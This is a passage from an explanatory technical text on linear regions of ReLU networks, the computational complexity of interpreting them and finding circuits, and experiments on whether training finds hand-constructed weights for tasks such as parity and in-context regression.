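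Villani and Schoots also propose using the rewritten form to check whether two networks compute the same function everywhere. They write that sorting the linear models and border conditions into a fixed order turns all identical functions into the same shallow network. As described, this claim is too strong, because adding a hidden unit with an output weight of zero leaves the function unchanged but cuts some regions in two, and the program would list the extra pieces. One can still compare the two networks by overlaying their regions and checking that the formulas agree wherever two regions overlap.

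These checks require units with a finite number of linear pieces. A smooth activation function, such as the S-shaped tanh, has a different slope at almost every point, and in Aytekin's third version even one smooth unit makes the tree infinitely wide. Chu and colleagues left smooth functions to future work. Monke and colleagues suggest replacing a smooth curve with straight segments, but the tree then only approximates the network and is much larger. With ten segments per unit instead of two, a network with four hidden units has 10,000 possible leaves instead of 16.

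Even a finite, exact tree can fail to show that a network repeats one simple operation. The ten-layer sawtooth $T^{10}$ applies the same tent map ten times and needs only 20 units. In each layer, one unit switches when the input from the previous layer passes one half. A tree has to express this condition in terms of the original input. At the second level it becomes two thresholds, $x = \tfrac14$ and $x = \tfrac34$, and by the tenth level it becomes 512. Altogether the tree has 1,023 thresholds and 1,024 leaves, and no part of it represents the repeated tent map.

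## The number of regions in trained networks and the cost of questioning them

A complete list of regions can make a simple mechanism hard to see, as we saw with the sawtooth's tree. The list may also be too long to read. The theorems on maximum region counts do not give its length for a typical network, but Boris Hanin and David Rolnick studied the typical number in two 2019 papers.

### How many regions random weights produce

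*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) begins with a network that has one input. As the input increases, it enters a new region whenever a unit's weighted sum crosses the level set by its bias. A unit creates many borders between regions only if its sum crosses that level repeatedly. This requires either large, steep swings in the sum or a bias inside the narrow band where small swings occur. Both are rare with random weights of the usual size, so each unit adds a roughly constant number of borders on average. The expected number of regions on an interval is then proportional to the number of units, however many layers they form.

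The sawtooth network has far more regions because its weights are carefully coordinated. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, and much of the sawtooth disappeared.

Their other paper, on activation patterns, extends the result to regions in higher dimensions. Let $N$ be the number of ReLU units and $d$ the number of inputs. For any sufficiently large cube $C$ in the input space, Hanin and Rolnick prove that

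$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{number of regions that meet } C]}{\text{volume of } C} \;\le\; \begin{cases} (TN)^d / d! & \text{if } N \ge d, \\ 2^N & \text{if } N \le d. \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over random weights and biases, and $T$ is a constant that depends on how they are distributed. The theorem assumes that:

- the weights have a continuous probability distribution, and no two connections share a weight;
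- each bias remains random even when we know all the weights and the other biases, and its probability is not too concentrated around any value;
- the average steepness of every unit's sum is bounded at every input, as are the averages of its higher powers.

The usual random starting weights satisfy these conditions in wide networks. The weights may depend on one another, so the theorem can cover the weights that training produces from many random starts. But training could make the sums steeper or tie the biases closely to the weights, and either change would increase $T$. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledge that nothing guarantees the constants stay bounded during training, so their claim about trained networks depends on measurements. The theorem also excludes convolutional networks because it doesn't allow shared weights, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result for them.

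They argue informally that a network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs typically divides the whole input space into about $N^d/d!$ regions, the same number as a single hidden layer with $N$ units. For a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this gives $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$ regions. The formula for maximum counts implies that some choice of weights would give the same network at least 34.7 million.

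### The same estimate for an image

The estimate grows very quickly with the number of inputs. A network with 3,000 units and two inputs has about 4.5 million regions. With 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit in the MNIST data set, the estimate is $3{,}000^{784}/784!$, which has 796 digits. The number of conceivable activation patterns, $2^{3000}$, has 904 digits. So a typical network uses only a minute fraction of the conceivable patterns but still has far too many regions to list.

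For a small network with many inputs, the theorem's bound is no lower than the total number of on-off combinations of the units. With 96 units and 784 inputs, both are $2^{96}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

### Counts before and after training

Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST until they classified 95 to 98 percent of new digits correctly. They counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training picture. Before training, the number of regions was very close to the number of units, $N$. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but stayed within a small factor of its starting value. The average distance from a random input to the nearest border also changed little, staying between about $0.4/N$ and $1.5/N$. Counts on two-dimensional slices through the input space started near $N^2/2$ and followed the same pattern.

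Recognising digits might not require many regions, so Hanin and Rolnick also trained networks to memorise random labels, a task where more regions should help. The number of regions rose, but only by a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the scale of the starting weights made little difference. With the largest set of random points, training failed and the increase disappeared.

An accurate classifier and a network with random weights can therefore have nearly the same number of regions, so we cannot use the count to identify what training has added. These trained networks also had far fewer regions than the maximum, which weakens the explanation of deep learning by maximum region counts. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making training easier than by increasing expressivity.

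Complete counts for small trained networks agree well with the estimate. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) count regions by starting from one, using linear programming to find which of its borders lead to a neighbour, and repeating this for every new region. They trained networks with 16 units in each hidden layer to separate three clusters of artificial data. The first four rows of the table give averages over repeated runs, and the last row is for a network trained on California house prices.

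| Inputs | Hidden units | Estimate $N^d/d!$ | Regions found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 43,691 | 42,243 |
| 4 | 48 | 221,184 | about 223,000 |
| 4 | 64 | 699,051 | about 624,000 |
| 5 | 64 | 8.9 million | about 5 million |
| 8 | 128 | 1.8 trillion | search stopped at 8 million |

The hidden layers of the five-input network have 912 weights and biases, but writing out a linear model for each of the network's regions would take tens of millions of numbers. The eight million regions found in the house-price network are less than 0.001% of the estimated total.

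Gaines and Bi prove that, for almost all weights, a region has at most $2d$ neighbours on average, where $d$ is the number of inputs, however wide or deep the network is. With five inputs, that is at most ten neighbours on average. An engineer could therefore inspect the regions around one input even when mapping all of them is infeasible, though for a picture with 784 pixels the bound rises to 1,568 neighbours.

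A low count can also be a sign of failed training. In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two inputs and three layers of 32 units on random points with random labels. They counted every region inside a square around the origin, and each network began with about 1,150. By the end of training, the count had risen to about 4,200 with 500 points but fallen to about 40 with 10,000 points, where the network failed to form a useful boundary between the classes.

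Qi and colleagues describe this drop as reduced use of the network's capacity as the task becomes more complex. But in these experiments, greater complexity means more random labels, and the drop coincides with poor training. The optimiser also affects the count. With 5,000 points, plain stochastic gradient descent left 962 regions, while Adam, the standard method, left 452. We can't infer a task's complexity from the region count without also checking how well the network has learned the task.

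### Where training puts the borders

Training may change the arrangement of regions much more than their number. *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) gives a formula for how many times units switch along a line between two data points when the weights are random. The formula predicts the counts accurately before training. After training, the changes in these counts differ strongly depending on whether the line joins examples of the same class or of different classes. The paper also cites earlier measurements in which, late in training, regions moved away from the data points and towards the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

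Gaines and Bi also found that regions containing training data had more neighbours than average. These regions were more likely than others to extend to infinity in the two classification tasks, but less likely to in the house-price task. Gaines and Bi suggest that a classifier needs most of its borders between the classes, which leaves many data points in the outer regions, whereas a network that predicts prices has to bend around the data. They leave a full explanation to further research.

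### The polytope lens

If training arranges borders according to class, a region or a group of neighbouring regions might have a recognisable meaning. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed such groups as basic units for mechanistic interpretability. A polytope is a flat-sided shape, here a region. The researchers mostly divided the space of a hidden layer's activations, rather than the input space, according to which units in later layers are on or off.

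Black and colleagues wanted an alternative to two common units of description. One is the single neuron, which often responds to unrelated things. In the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, one neuron responds to both dogs' noses and metal poles. The other is the direction, a weighted combination of neurons. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same positive number keeps their direction the same, but neurons in later layers may switch on or off. When Black and colleagues did this to InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the predicted class changed to cheetah.

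Within a single polytope a direction has a fixed effect, and neighbouring polytopes usually have similar functions because they differ in the state of only one unit. From this, Black and colleagues derived three predictions:

- A direction with several meanings passes through several groups of polytopes, each of which has one meaning.
- Borders are denser between activations with different meanings than between activations with the same meaning.
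- Scaling up an activation changes its meaning when it crosses a dense band of borders.

To test the prediction about single meanings, they grouped activations from InceptionV1 and from GPT2-Small, a small language model. Most of the groups appeared to have one meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA letters or a particular emotional state. Grouping only by which neurons were active also worked, even though this ignores how strongly each neuron was active.

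This is weak evidence for polytopes in particular, because similar activations tend to have similar meanings on almost any account. Black and colleagues remark that any method that groups sufficiently close activations should succeed. They also used non-negative matrix factorisation, a standard technique, to find directions in the same layers, and most of those directions also had a single meaning across many polytopes.

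The test of border density was more specific than the total counts and, unlike them, showed an effect of training. Border density for a pair of pictures is the number of units in later layers whose states differ, divided by the distance between the two activations. In the trained InceptionV1, but not in an untrained network, borders were denser between pictures of different classes than between pictures of the same class. The difference was small but statistically very clear, and it grew in layers closer to the output.

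The prediction about scaling was only partly correct. Scaling an activation down towards zero took it through a dense shell of borders between regions about halfway to the origin. Scaling it up took it across fewer and fewer borders, but the predicted class still changed. The dense borders therefore marked at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

Black and colleagues conceded that polytopes are "far more difficult to reason about than directions", and they were unsure whether the gains justified the difficulty. In particular, groups of polytopes do not break a description into independent parts. If a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no properties, ten directions could describe them, but a list of groups might need 1,024 entries, one for each combination. Black and colleagues also left open how to treat smooth activation functions and attention,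 the operation by which language models combine information from different words.

They considered finding a larger set of directions, only a few of which are active at once, to be a crucial step towards understanding networks. Three of them, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, published early work on finding such directions with sparse autoencoders in December 2022. That approach became much more widely used in interpretability than the polytope lens. Research on regions has continued for other purposes, among which Gaines and Bi list testing robustness, formal verification and detecting toxic text in language models.

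### What it costs to answer a question

Answering a particular question about a network may not require a map of all its regions, since a program could try to work out the answer directly from the weights. Complexity theory studies how the time this takes grows with the size of the problem. Researchers usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size.

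Even simple questions about regions can be intractable. For a network with one hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues prove that a program can check in polynomial time whether the function bends anywhere. The program groups the units that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel, as in $\max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x$. But counting the regions exactly is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region, when regions are defined by formula, is NP-hard. Polynomial-time methods cannot even approximate the count to within an exponential factor, unless standard assumptions of complexity theory are false.

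Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, apply the same kind of analysis to explanations of single decisions. Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Take a model that accepts an application when $2a + b + c \ge 2$, where each input is 0 or 1, and suppose that it accepts the application $(1, 1, 0)$. We can ask several questions about it:

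- What is the smallest number of changes that reverses the decision? Setting $a$ to 0 is enough, so the answer is one.
- Which inputs are sufficient for the decision, whatever the others are? Here $a = 1$ is sufficient on its own.
- If we fix some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance? With $a = 0$, only one of the four ways does.

The table shows how hard these questions are for three kinds of model. In an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds one, and most researchers believe no such method exists. In a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to check. The class $\Sigma_2^p$ is harder still, because even checking a proposed solution can require solving a coNP-complete problem.

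| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most $k$ changes reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of inputs sufficient? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is some set of at most $k$ inputs sufficient? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| How many completions give a yes? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

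For a linear model, we can rank the inputs by how strongly each supports the decision. Reversing the top $k$ inputs shows whether $k$ changes are enough to alter the decision, and fixing them shows whether some set of $k$ inputs is enough to guarantee it. A hidden layer makes this ranking unreliable because the effect of one input can depend on the others.

Some questions are harder to answer for trees and others for linear models. The favourable results for trees in the table do not carry over to a tree made by exactly rewriting a network, because the trees studied by Barceló and colleagues test one input at a time, whereas a rewritten network tests weighted sums. Even a tree with a single test of this kind is a linear model, for which counting completions is #P-complete.

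### Hardness as a result about expressivity

The proofs of hardness use constructions much like those in expressivity proofs. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit $\max(0, 1 - x)$ computes "not $x$", and $\max(0, x + y - 1)$ computes "$x$ and $y$". Barceló and colleagues combine such units to turn any logical formula into a ReLU network of similar size. Counting the inputs that the network accepts is then the same as counting the formula's solutions. Because ReLU networks can express every formula, a method that could count accepted inputs for every network could also count solutions for every formula.

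Worst-case hardness has the same limitation as an expressivity proof because it shows that some weights make the question hard, but not that training produces such weights. A trained network might have a structure that makes its decisions easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues call for a finer analysis of what makes a class of models hard to interpret in practice.

Small problems also remain feasible. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations. For larger problems, we can accept a weaker result. Finding the smallest sufficient set of inputs in a decision tree is NP-complete, but we can start with all the inputs and drop each one that isn't needed. This takes polynomial time and leaves a sufficient set from which no input can be removed, although a smaller one may exist.

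Sampling can replace counting when a rough answer will do. If we try 10,000 random completions, the share the network accepts will usually be within about one percentage point of the true share. But sampling can't reliably distinguish a network that never accepts from one that accepts a single completion in a trillion.

The choice of which inputs to consider can make even a simple model hard to explain. A set of pixels might not be sufficient to fix the decision only because some meaningless pattern in the other pixels would change it, so we may want to ignore unrealistic pictures, which requires a way to recognise them. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show that if we use a neural network to recognise them, the main difficulty is answering questions about that network, even when we want to explain a tree or a linear model.

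Barceló and colleagues do not claim that interpretability should be defined by computational difficulty. A program can quickly answer most of these questions about a linear model with thousands of inputs, but such a model may still fail Lipton's tests of transparency.

### Finding circuits

The questions above concern only the relation between a network's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability also study which internal units and connections produce a behaviour, and they call such a set a circuit. A circuit that is sufficient for one input may fail on others. In the network computed by hand at the start, $h_3$ and $k_3$ are off for the input $(1, 3)$, and removing them leaves a circuit of four units that still outputs −1. No smaller set of units does so. At $(3, -2)$, however, this circuit outputs 0, while the whole network outputs 2.

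With six units, we can find the smallest circuit by checking all 64 subsets. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard this task is in general. It covers many versions of the task for fully connected networks, including finding circuits that reproduce the output for one input and circuits that do so for all inputs. Many versions are intractable, and several remain so even when quantities such as circuit size are small or when an approximate answer is acceptable.

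They also prove that some more modest tasks are tractable. For example, for a single input, we can remove one unit at a time, keep each removal that leaves the output unchanged, and repeat until no single unit can be removed without changing the output. With $N$ units, this takes at most about $N^2$ runs of the network. The result is a working circuit, but removing units in a different order may give a different circuit, and neither is necessarily the smallest. Determining whether a particular unit is essential to every possible circuit would require a stronger result.

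Practical methods for language models also don't guarantee the smallest circuit. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which estimates a graph of connections between the model's components. The computation it needs grows roughly as the square of the number of model locations the researcher includes. This is consistent with the hardness results because the estimated graph need not be the smallest circuit. Other researchers are trying to attach proofs to the circuits that programs find, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). A proof that a circuit matches the network over a range of inputs would rule out failures like the one at $(3, -2)$ within that range.

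## Experiments on whether training finds the constructed solutions

Researchers can test whether training finds a construction's weights by training a network on a task for which a construction exists and comparing the result with the construction. Huang's trained examples are not such a test, because Huang worked out the weights after seeing the regions that training had produced. Other researchers have fixed the target in advance, and in the best-known case the target had no pattern.

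### True labels and random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same architectures again with the same settings. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly.

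| Network | Parameters | True labels: training pictures | True labels: new pictures | Random labels: training pictures | Random labels: new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100.0 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 9.8 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100.0 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100.0 | 52.4 | 100.0 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 100.0 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

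The networks trained on random labels memorised the training set almost perfectly, but on new pictures they did no better than guessing, which gives 10 percent accuracy with ten classes. Memorising took only a little longer than learning the true labels. The networks could also fit labels attached to pictures of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger collection, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

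The architecture and training method were the same for both sets of labels, so the range of functions the architecture can express cannot explain why the networks trained on true labels generalise. Architecture does affect generalisation, since Inception did far better on new pictures than the network with one hidden layer. But both networks could represent the true labels of all the training pictures, so Inception's advantage must come from which of the functions that fit those labels each network tends to learn.

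Zhang and colleagues also construct a network that fits any labels. For $n$ points with $d$ coordinates, it has one hidden layer and $2n + d$ parameters:

$$F(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(0,\; a \cdot x - b_j).$$

The weights $a$ turn each point into a different number, and each point has its own unit with a threshold just below that number. Suppose three points become 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The first point requires $w_1 = 1$. The second requires $2w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so $w_2 = -2$, and the third requires $3w_1 + 2w_2 + w_3 = 1$, so $w_3 = 2$.

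For CIFAR10, the construction needs about 102,000 parameters, less than a tenth as many as the smallest trained network. But it needs 50,000 hidden units, one for each picture. The trained network with one hidden layer had only 512, so training must have found another way to memorise the labels.

One response is to count only the functions that training can reach, which *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls an architecture's effective capacity, as opposed to its nominal capacity. The networks fit the random labels, so training is not limited to simple functions, and such a limit cannot explain why they generalise well. Training might still produce a simple function when one fits the data, and a complicated one only when no simple function does.

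Regularisation, the deliberate measures that engineers take against memorising, is not the main source of the preference either. Inception's accuracy on new pictures was 85.8 percent without two common measures, randomly cropping the pictures and penalising large weights, and 89.1 percent with them.

### Fractals that deep networks can represent

Training can also miss a good function that the architecture can represent. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) studies this with fractals, which deep networks can represent by folding, much as repeated tent maps produce a sawtooth. The paper's simplest example is the Cantor set, built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After $n$ rounds, $2^n$ short intervals remain, and the network has to distinguish points in these intervals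 from points in the gaps.

After ten rounds there are 1,024 intervals. No two can share a linear piece of the network's graph, because the output must change sign in the gap between them. A network with one hidden layer therefore needs at least 1,023 units. A deep network can fold the left and right halves of the set on top of each other, round after round, and needs only 20 hidden layers of ten units. This assumes that no examples lie too close to the ends of the intervals.

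Whether training succeeds depends on where the negative examples lie. If many of them are in the wide gaps, a crude classifier gets a good share right, and training can improve on it. If they are all in the narrowest gaps, training may have nothing to improve on. A network with random weights bends in few places, and the intervals left after many rounds cover very little of the line, so probably no bend falls inside any of them. The network is then affine on each interval. Each interval from a round or more before the last contains as many positive as negative examples, arranged symmetrically around the same centres, so their effects on every weight cancel and the gradient is zero.

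Malach and Shalev-Shwartz prove that this happens with high probability, but the guarantee needs very fine fractals. For networks deep enough to represent the set, with hidden layers of ten units and a probability of 95 percent, it starts to apply at 34 rounds. The narrowest gaps are then about $6 \times 10^{-17}$ wide, which is smaller than the spacing between double-precision numbers near 1. The theorem also describes the gradient at the start of training, averaged over all possible examples. The argument that using random samples will not make training succeed is less formal.

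The experiments used a coarser, two-dimensional Cantor set with five rounds. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz trained networks on 50,000 examples for a million steps. When the negative examples were spread evenly over the five gap sizes, the best network with one hidden layer reached 74 percent accuracy, and the best with five layers reached 99 percent. On the finest of six distributions, no network with five layers exceeded 78 percent.

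For this last task, the architecture could represent a much better solution than the one training found. The 99 percent network had 200 units per layer. Negative examples from each gap size made up a tenth of its test data, so it can have misclassified only a small share of those in the narrowest gaps. If the examples within each gap size are distributed the same way in both distributions, its weights would classify more than 90 percent of the finest distribution correctly. Training the same architecture directly on that distribution gave 71 percent.

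The effect did not appear on the Sierpinski triangle, a fractal made of three copies of itself. Wide networks reached about 97 percent on all six distributions, perhaps because five rounds produce fewer pieces. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient-based training of a deep network generally fails if shallow networks can barely do better than guessing. If they are right, deep networks do not learn the functions that give the most dramatic depth-separation theorems.

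### Parity in transformers

Researchers could examine the constructed weights more closely for the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer represents each symbol of a text by a list of numbers. In its attention layers, each position receives a weighted average of information from other positions, and separate averages computed in parallel are called heads. The parity task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. It was unclear whether a transformer could do this for strings of every length until *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gave weights that do.

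Let $k$ be the number of 1s and $n$ the number of positions, including a special symbol at position 0 where the network gives its answer. For the string 10110, $k = 3$ and $n = 6$. The network works as follows:

1. An attention layer averages over all positions equally, which gives $k/n$.
2. At each position $i$, three ReLU units compute $\tfrac{1}{n}[\max(0, k-i-1) - 2\max(0, k-i) + \max(0, k-i+1)]$. This is a bump that equals $1/n$ at position $k$ and zero at every other position.
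3. A second attention layer has two heads, one favouring odd positions and the other even positions. Subtracting their averages gives a positive number if the bump is at an odd position and a negative number if it is at an even one.

When $n$ is even, the final number is $(-1)^{k+1}\, 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where the constant $c$ sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $c = 1$, the string 10110 gives 0.042, which the output layer converts into a 51.1 percent probability that the count is odd. For a string of 999 symbols with an odd count, the probability is 50.00004 percent. The answer is always correct, but its probability is only slightly above 50 percent. Chiang and Cholak fix this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales the numbers at each position to a fixed spread and so can enlarge small differences.

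In tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the constructed weights made no mistakes. Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encoding, but these did not learn parity under any of the settings they tried. They also varied the weight that produces $k/n$ in the construction and found that the error rose and fell rapidly near the weight's correct value of 1. This happens because changing the weight moves the bump. If the weight is 1.01 and the string contains one hundred 1s, the bump appears at position 101 instead of 100, and the answer is wrong. Gradient descent therefore has no steady slope to follow towards the correct value.

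This shows that one construction is hard to find, but parity has others, such as the three-layer network in *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025). A general explanation has to cover every set of weights that computes parity. Hahn and Rofin (2024) give such an explanation, based on average sensitivity, in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* The average sensitivity of a yes-or-no function is the average number of symbols in a string that would change the answer if flipped individually. For parity, this is the length of the string, because every flip changes the answer. For a majority vote it grows like the square root of the length, and for the question "Is the first symbol a 1?" it is always 1.

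Attention averages over positions, so in a long string a single symbol usually has only a small effect. To compute parity, the network has to enlarge this effect through large weights or layer normalisation, and small changes in the weights upset the enlargement. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output, 1 or −1, of a transformer with weights $\theta$, and let $\Delta$ be a random change of size $\rho$ to the weights. Hahn and Rofin study the average of

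$$\big(T_{\theta + \Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

over inputs and random changes. For a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity, they prove that this average approaches at least about 1 on very long strings, however small $\rho$ is. A network that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers, has the same error. So the weights that compute parity are isolated points, surrounded by weights that compute something quite different.

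This theorem holds for every set of weights, including learned ones, and Hahn and Rofin tested it on those. They trained separate transformers for each string length from 4 to 30. Some runs learned parity, including 39 at length 25. In those runs, the sensitivity to weight changes jumped just as the error fell to zero. This sensitivity increased with length for parity, but for the majority vote and the first-symbol task it was much lower and hardly increased. The successful runs show that "transformers cannot learn parity" is too strong, but they don't contradict Chiang and Cholak, who aimed for a network that handles strings of many lengths.

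Hahn and Rofin's theory also suggests that training favors functions with lower average sensitivity. They trained transformers on random yes-or-no functions of ten symbols, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On the remaining strings, the networks' answers followed functions with lower average sensitivity than the originals. However, the theorem describes the landscape of possible weights for very long inputs, not the path that training takes through it.

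Parity becomes easy if the network writes down the parity so far after each symbol, because each step then depends only on the previous answer and the next symbol. Transformers trained this way tolerated small weight changes even at lengths around 300. The final answer is still the same function of the string, but training can find this step-by-step procedure.

### A constructed learning algorithm found by training

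Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. One proposed explanation is that the fixed weights carry out gradient descent on the examples, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues show is possible in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Their task is linear regression. The input contains $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and a query $x_q$ whose $y$ is missing. If we start from a linear model with all weights zero and take one gradient step of size $\eta$, the prediction for the query is

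$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

An attention layer can compute exactly this. It compares the query with each example by multiplying their coordinates and adding up the products, then sums the values $y_i$, each weighted in proportion to its example's result. With examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), query 3 and $\eta = 0.2$, the two examples contribute 0.6 and 2.4, so the prediction is 3. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction because it raises the slope from 0 to 1. The construction omits the softmax, the part of ordinary attention that makes the weights positive and scales them to sum to 1.

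Von Oswald's group then trained a single attention layer of this kind on a stream of new regression problems, each with ten examples that had ten inputs apiece. The training objective rewarded accurate predictions for the query and had no term for matching gradient descent. The trained layer had the same error as one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions were almost identical to that step's. It also matched gradient descent on inputs of a different scale from those in training.

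Von Oswald and colleagues compared the weights as well as the outputs. Different weights can compute the same function, since doubling one matrix in a layer and halving another leaves the output unchanged. After correcting for this, the learned weights matched the construction, and weights partway between the two had the same error as either. This is much stronger evidence that training found the construction than equal outputs alone would be. The construction served as a hypothesis about the learned weights that the experiment could have refuted.

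But the layer is so simple that training had few other ways to solve the problem. Trained networks with several layers improved on plain gradient descent by also transforming the inputs, so the original construction no longer fully describes them. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but expect their results to explain only a limited part of a complex process.

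In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023), Shen, Mishra and Khashabi dispute the extension to language models. They distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by training on ordinary text do this for any well-defined task. Evidence for the first does not establish the second, especially since von Oswald's group trained their networks on regression problems, while language models learn by predicting the next word.

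The constructed weights also look unlike those of the language model LLaMA. At LLaMA's dimensions, more than 99.99 percent of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would be zero, while Shen and colleagues found far fewer entries near zero in LLaMA's actual matrices. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rotation of coordinates can turn matrices full of zeros into matrices with almost none without changing the computation.

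Their argument from order is stronger. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order does not matter. When Shen's group gave the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA eight examples in ten different orders, its outputs changed with the order, so in-context learning in this model is not exactly equivalent to ordinary gradient descent. It could still approximate gradient descent, or match a version that processes the examples in sequence. Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with retraining LLaMA, or parts of it, on the examples, and found that the two changed its outputs differently. This is evidence against an equivalence with retraining those parameters, but not necessarily against gradient descent on some small model represented inside the activations. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

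### Decision trees and the size of weights

The constructions that turn decision trees into networks face a different obstacle, because training often favours small weights. In *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, Kumar (2026) studies trees that test one input at a time, so the region they label positive is made up of one or more boxes in the input space. For networks with a single hidden layer, Kumar measures a function by its Radon total variation, which is roughly the least total weight such a network needs to produce the function, even with unlimited units.

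With one input, the norm essentially adds up all the changes in slope. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.1 has slope 10 in the middle and 0 on either side, so the slope changes by 20 in total. Over a distance of 0.01, the total is 200. A tree jumps from 0 to 1 over no distance, so its norm is infinite. Kumar proves that the norm is also infinite for boxes with any number of inputs. When the tree tests two or more different inputs, the norm generally stays infinite even if ramps replace the jumps. Blurring the whole box with a bell curve makes the norm finite, but Kumar's bound on it can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

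A network with bounded weights therefore cannot reproduce the tree's output as closely as we like. But it may still make the same decisions, because a classifier usually compares a continuous score with a threshold. Kumar constructs a smooth score with a finite norm that equals 1 inside a box and is lower everywhere outside it, so a threshold of 1 recovers the box exactly. However, points just outside the box score only just below 1, so a network that approximates this score needs a slightly lower threshold and will accept some of those points.

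Each point had five random coordinates between 0 and 1, and the box contained the 61 percent of points whose coordinates all lay between about 0.047 and 0.953. Kumar trained networks with one hidden layer on 80,000 points, used 20,000 more to choose a threshold, and tested on another 20,000. As the number of hidden units rose from 8 to 256, the networks fitted the box better, and half the sum of their squared weights rose from 24.1 to 374.8. This figure is only an upper limit on the norm of the learned function, because a wide network can have larger weights than it needs. Choosing a better threshold also substantially improved the overlap between a network's decisions and the true box, without changing the network's weights.

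So a network can match a tree's decisions without learning a score like the tree's output. A bank that uses the score to measure risk, or an engineer who looks at how the score changes with each input, may draw very different conclusions from two networks that accept the same applicants. Kumar's theorems do not cover deeper networks such as those in Huang's constructions.

### Predicting which solution training reaches

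Simon and colleagues place expressivity among the earliest theoretical questions in machine learning, and describe a later shift from studying what is possible to predicting what real networks do. For some simple models, such predictions are already exact. Suppose a linear model has two weights and one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and correct output 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and infinitely many others fit this example. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches (1, 2), because every step adds a multiple of the input (1, 2) to the weights. This solution also has the smallest sum of squared weights.

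Zhang and colleagues use this property of linear models to illustrate how the training method can select among functions that fit equally well. They do not claim it explains why some deep architectures generalise better than others. In deep networks, a weight's effect on the output depends on the other weights, so the training steps no longer follow such a simple direction.

Simon and colleagues point to progress on deep networks without activation functions, on infinitely wide networks, and on empirical laws that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of training data. They want a theory that makes quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, as the regression experiment could have refuted the gradient-descent construction. But they mainly want to describe averages and other summary statistics rather than what individual units compute.

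## Different weights that compute the same function

Many settings of the weights compute the same function, so even a theory that predicted exactly which function a training run produces would not explain the trained network's mechanism. Some of these settings differ only in ways that don't affect the mechanism. Others use different intermediate quantities, as the two hand-sized networks did.

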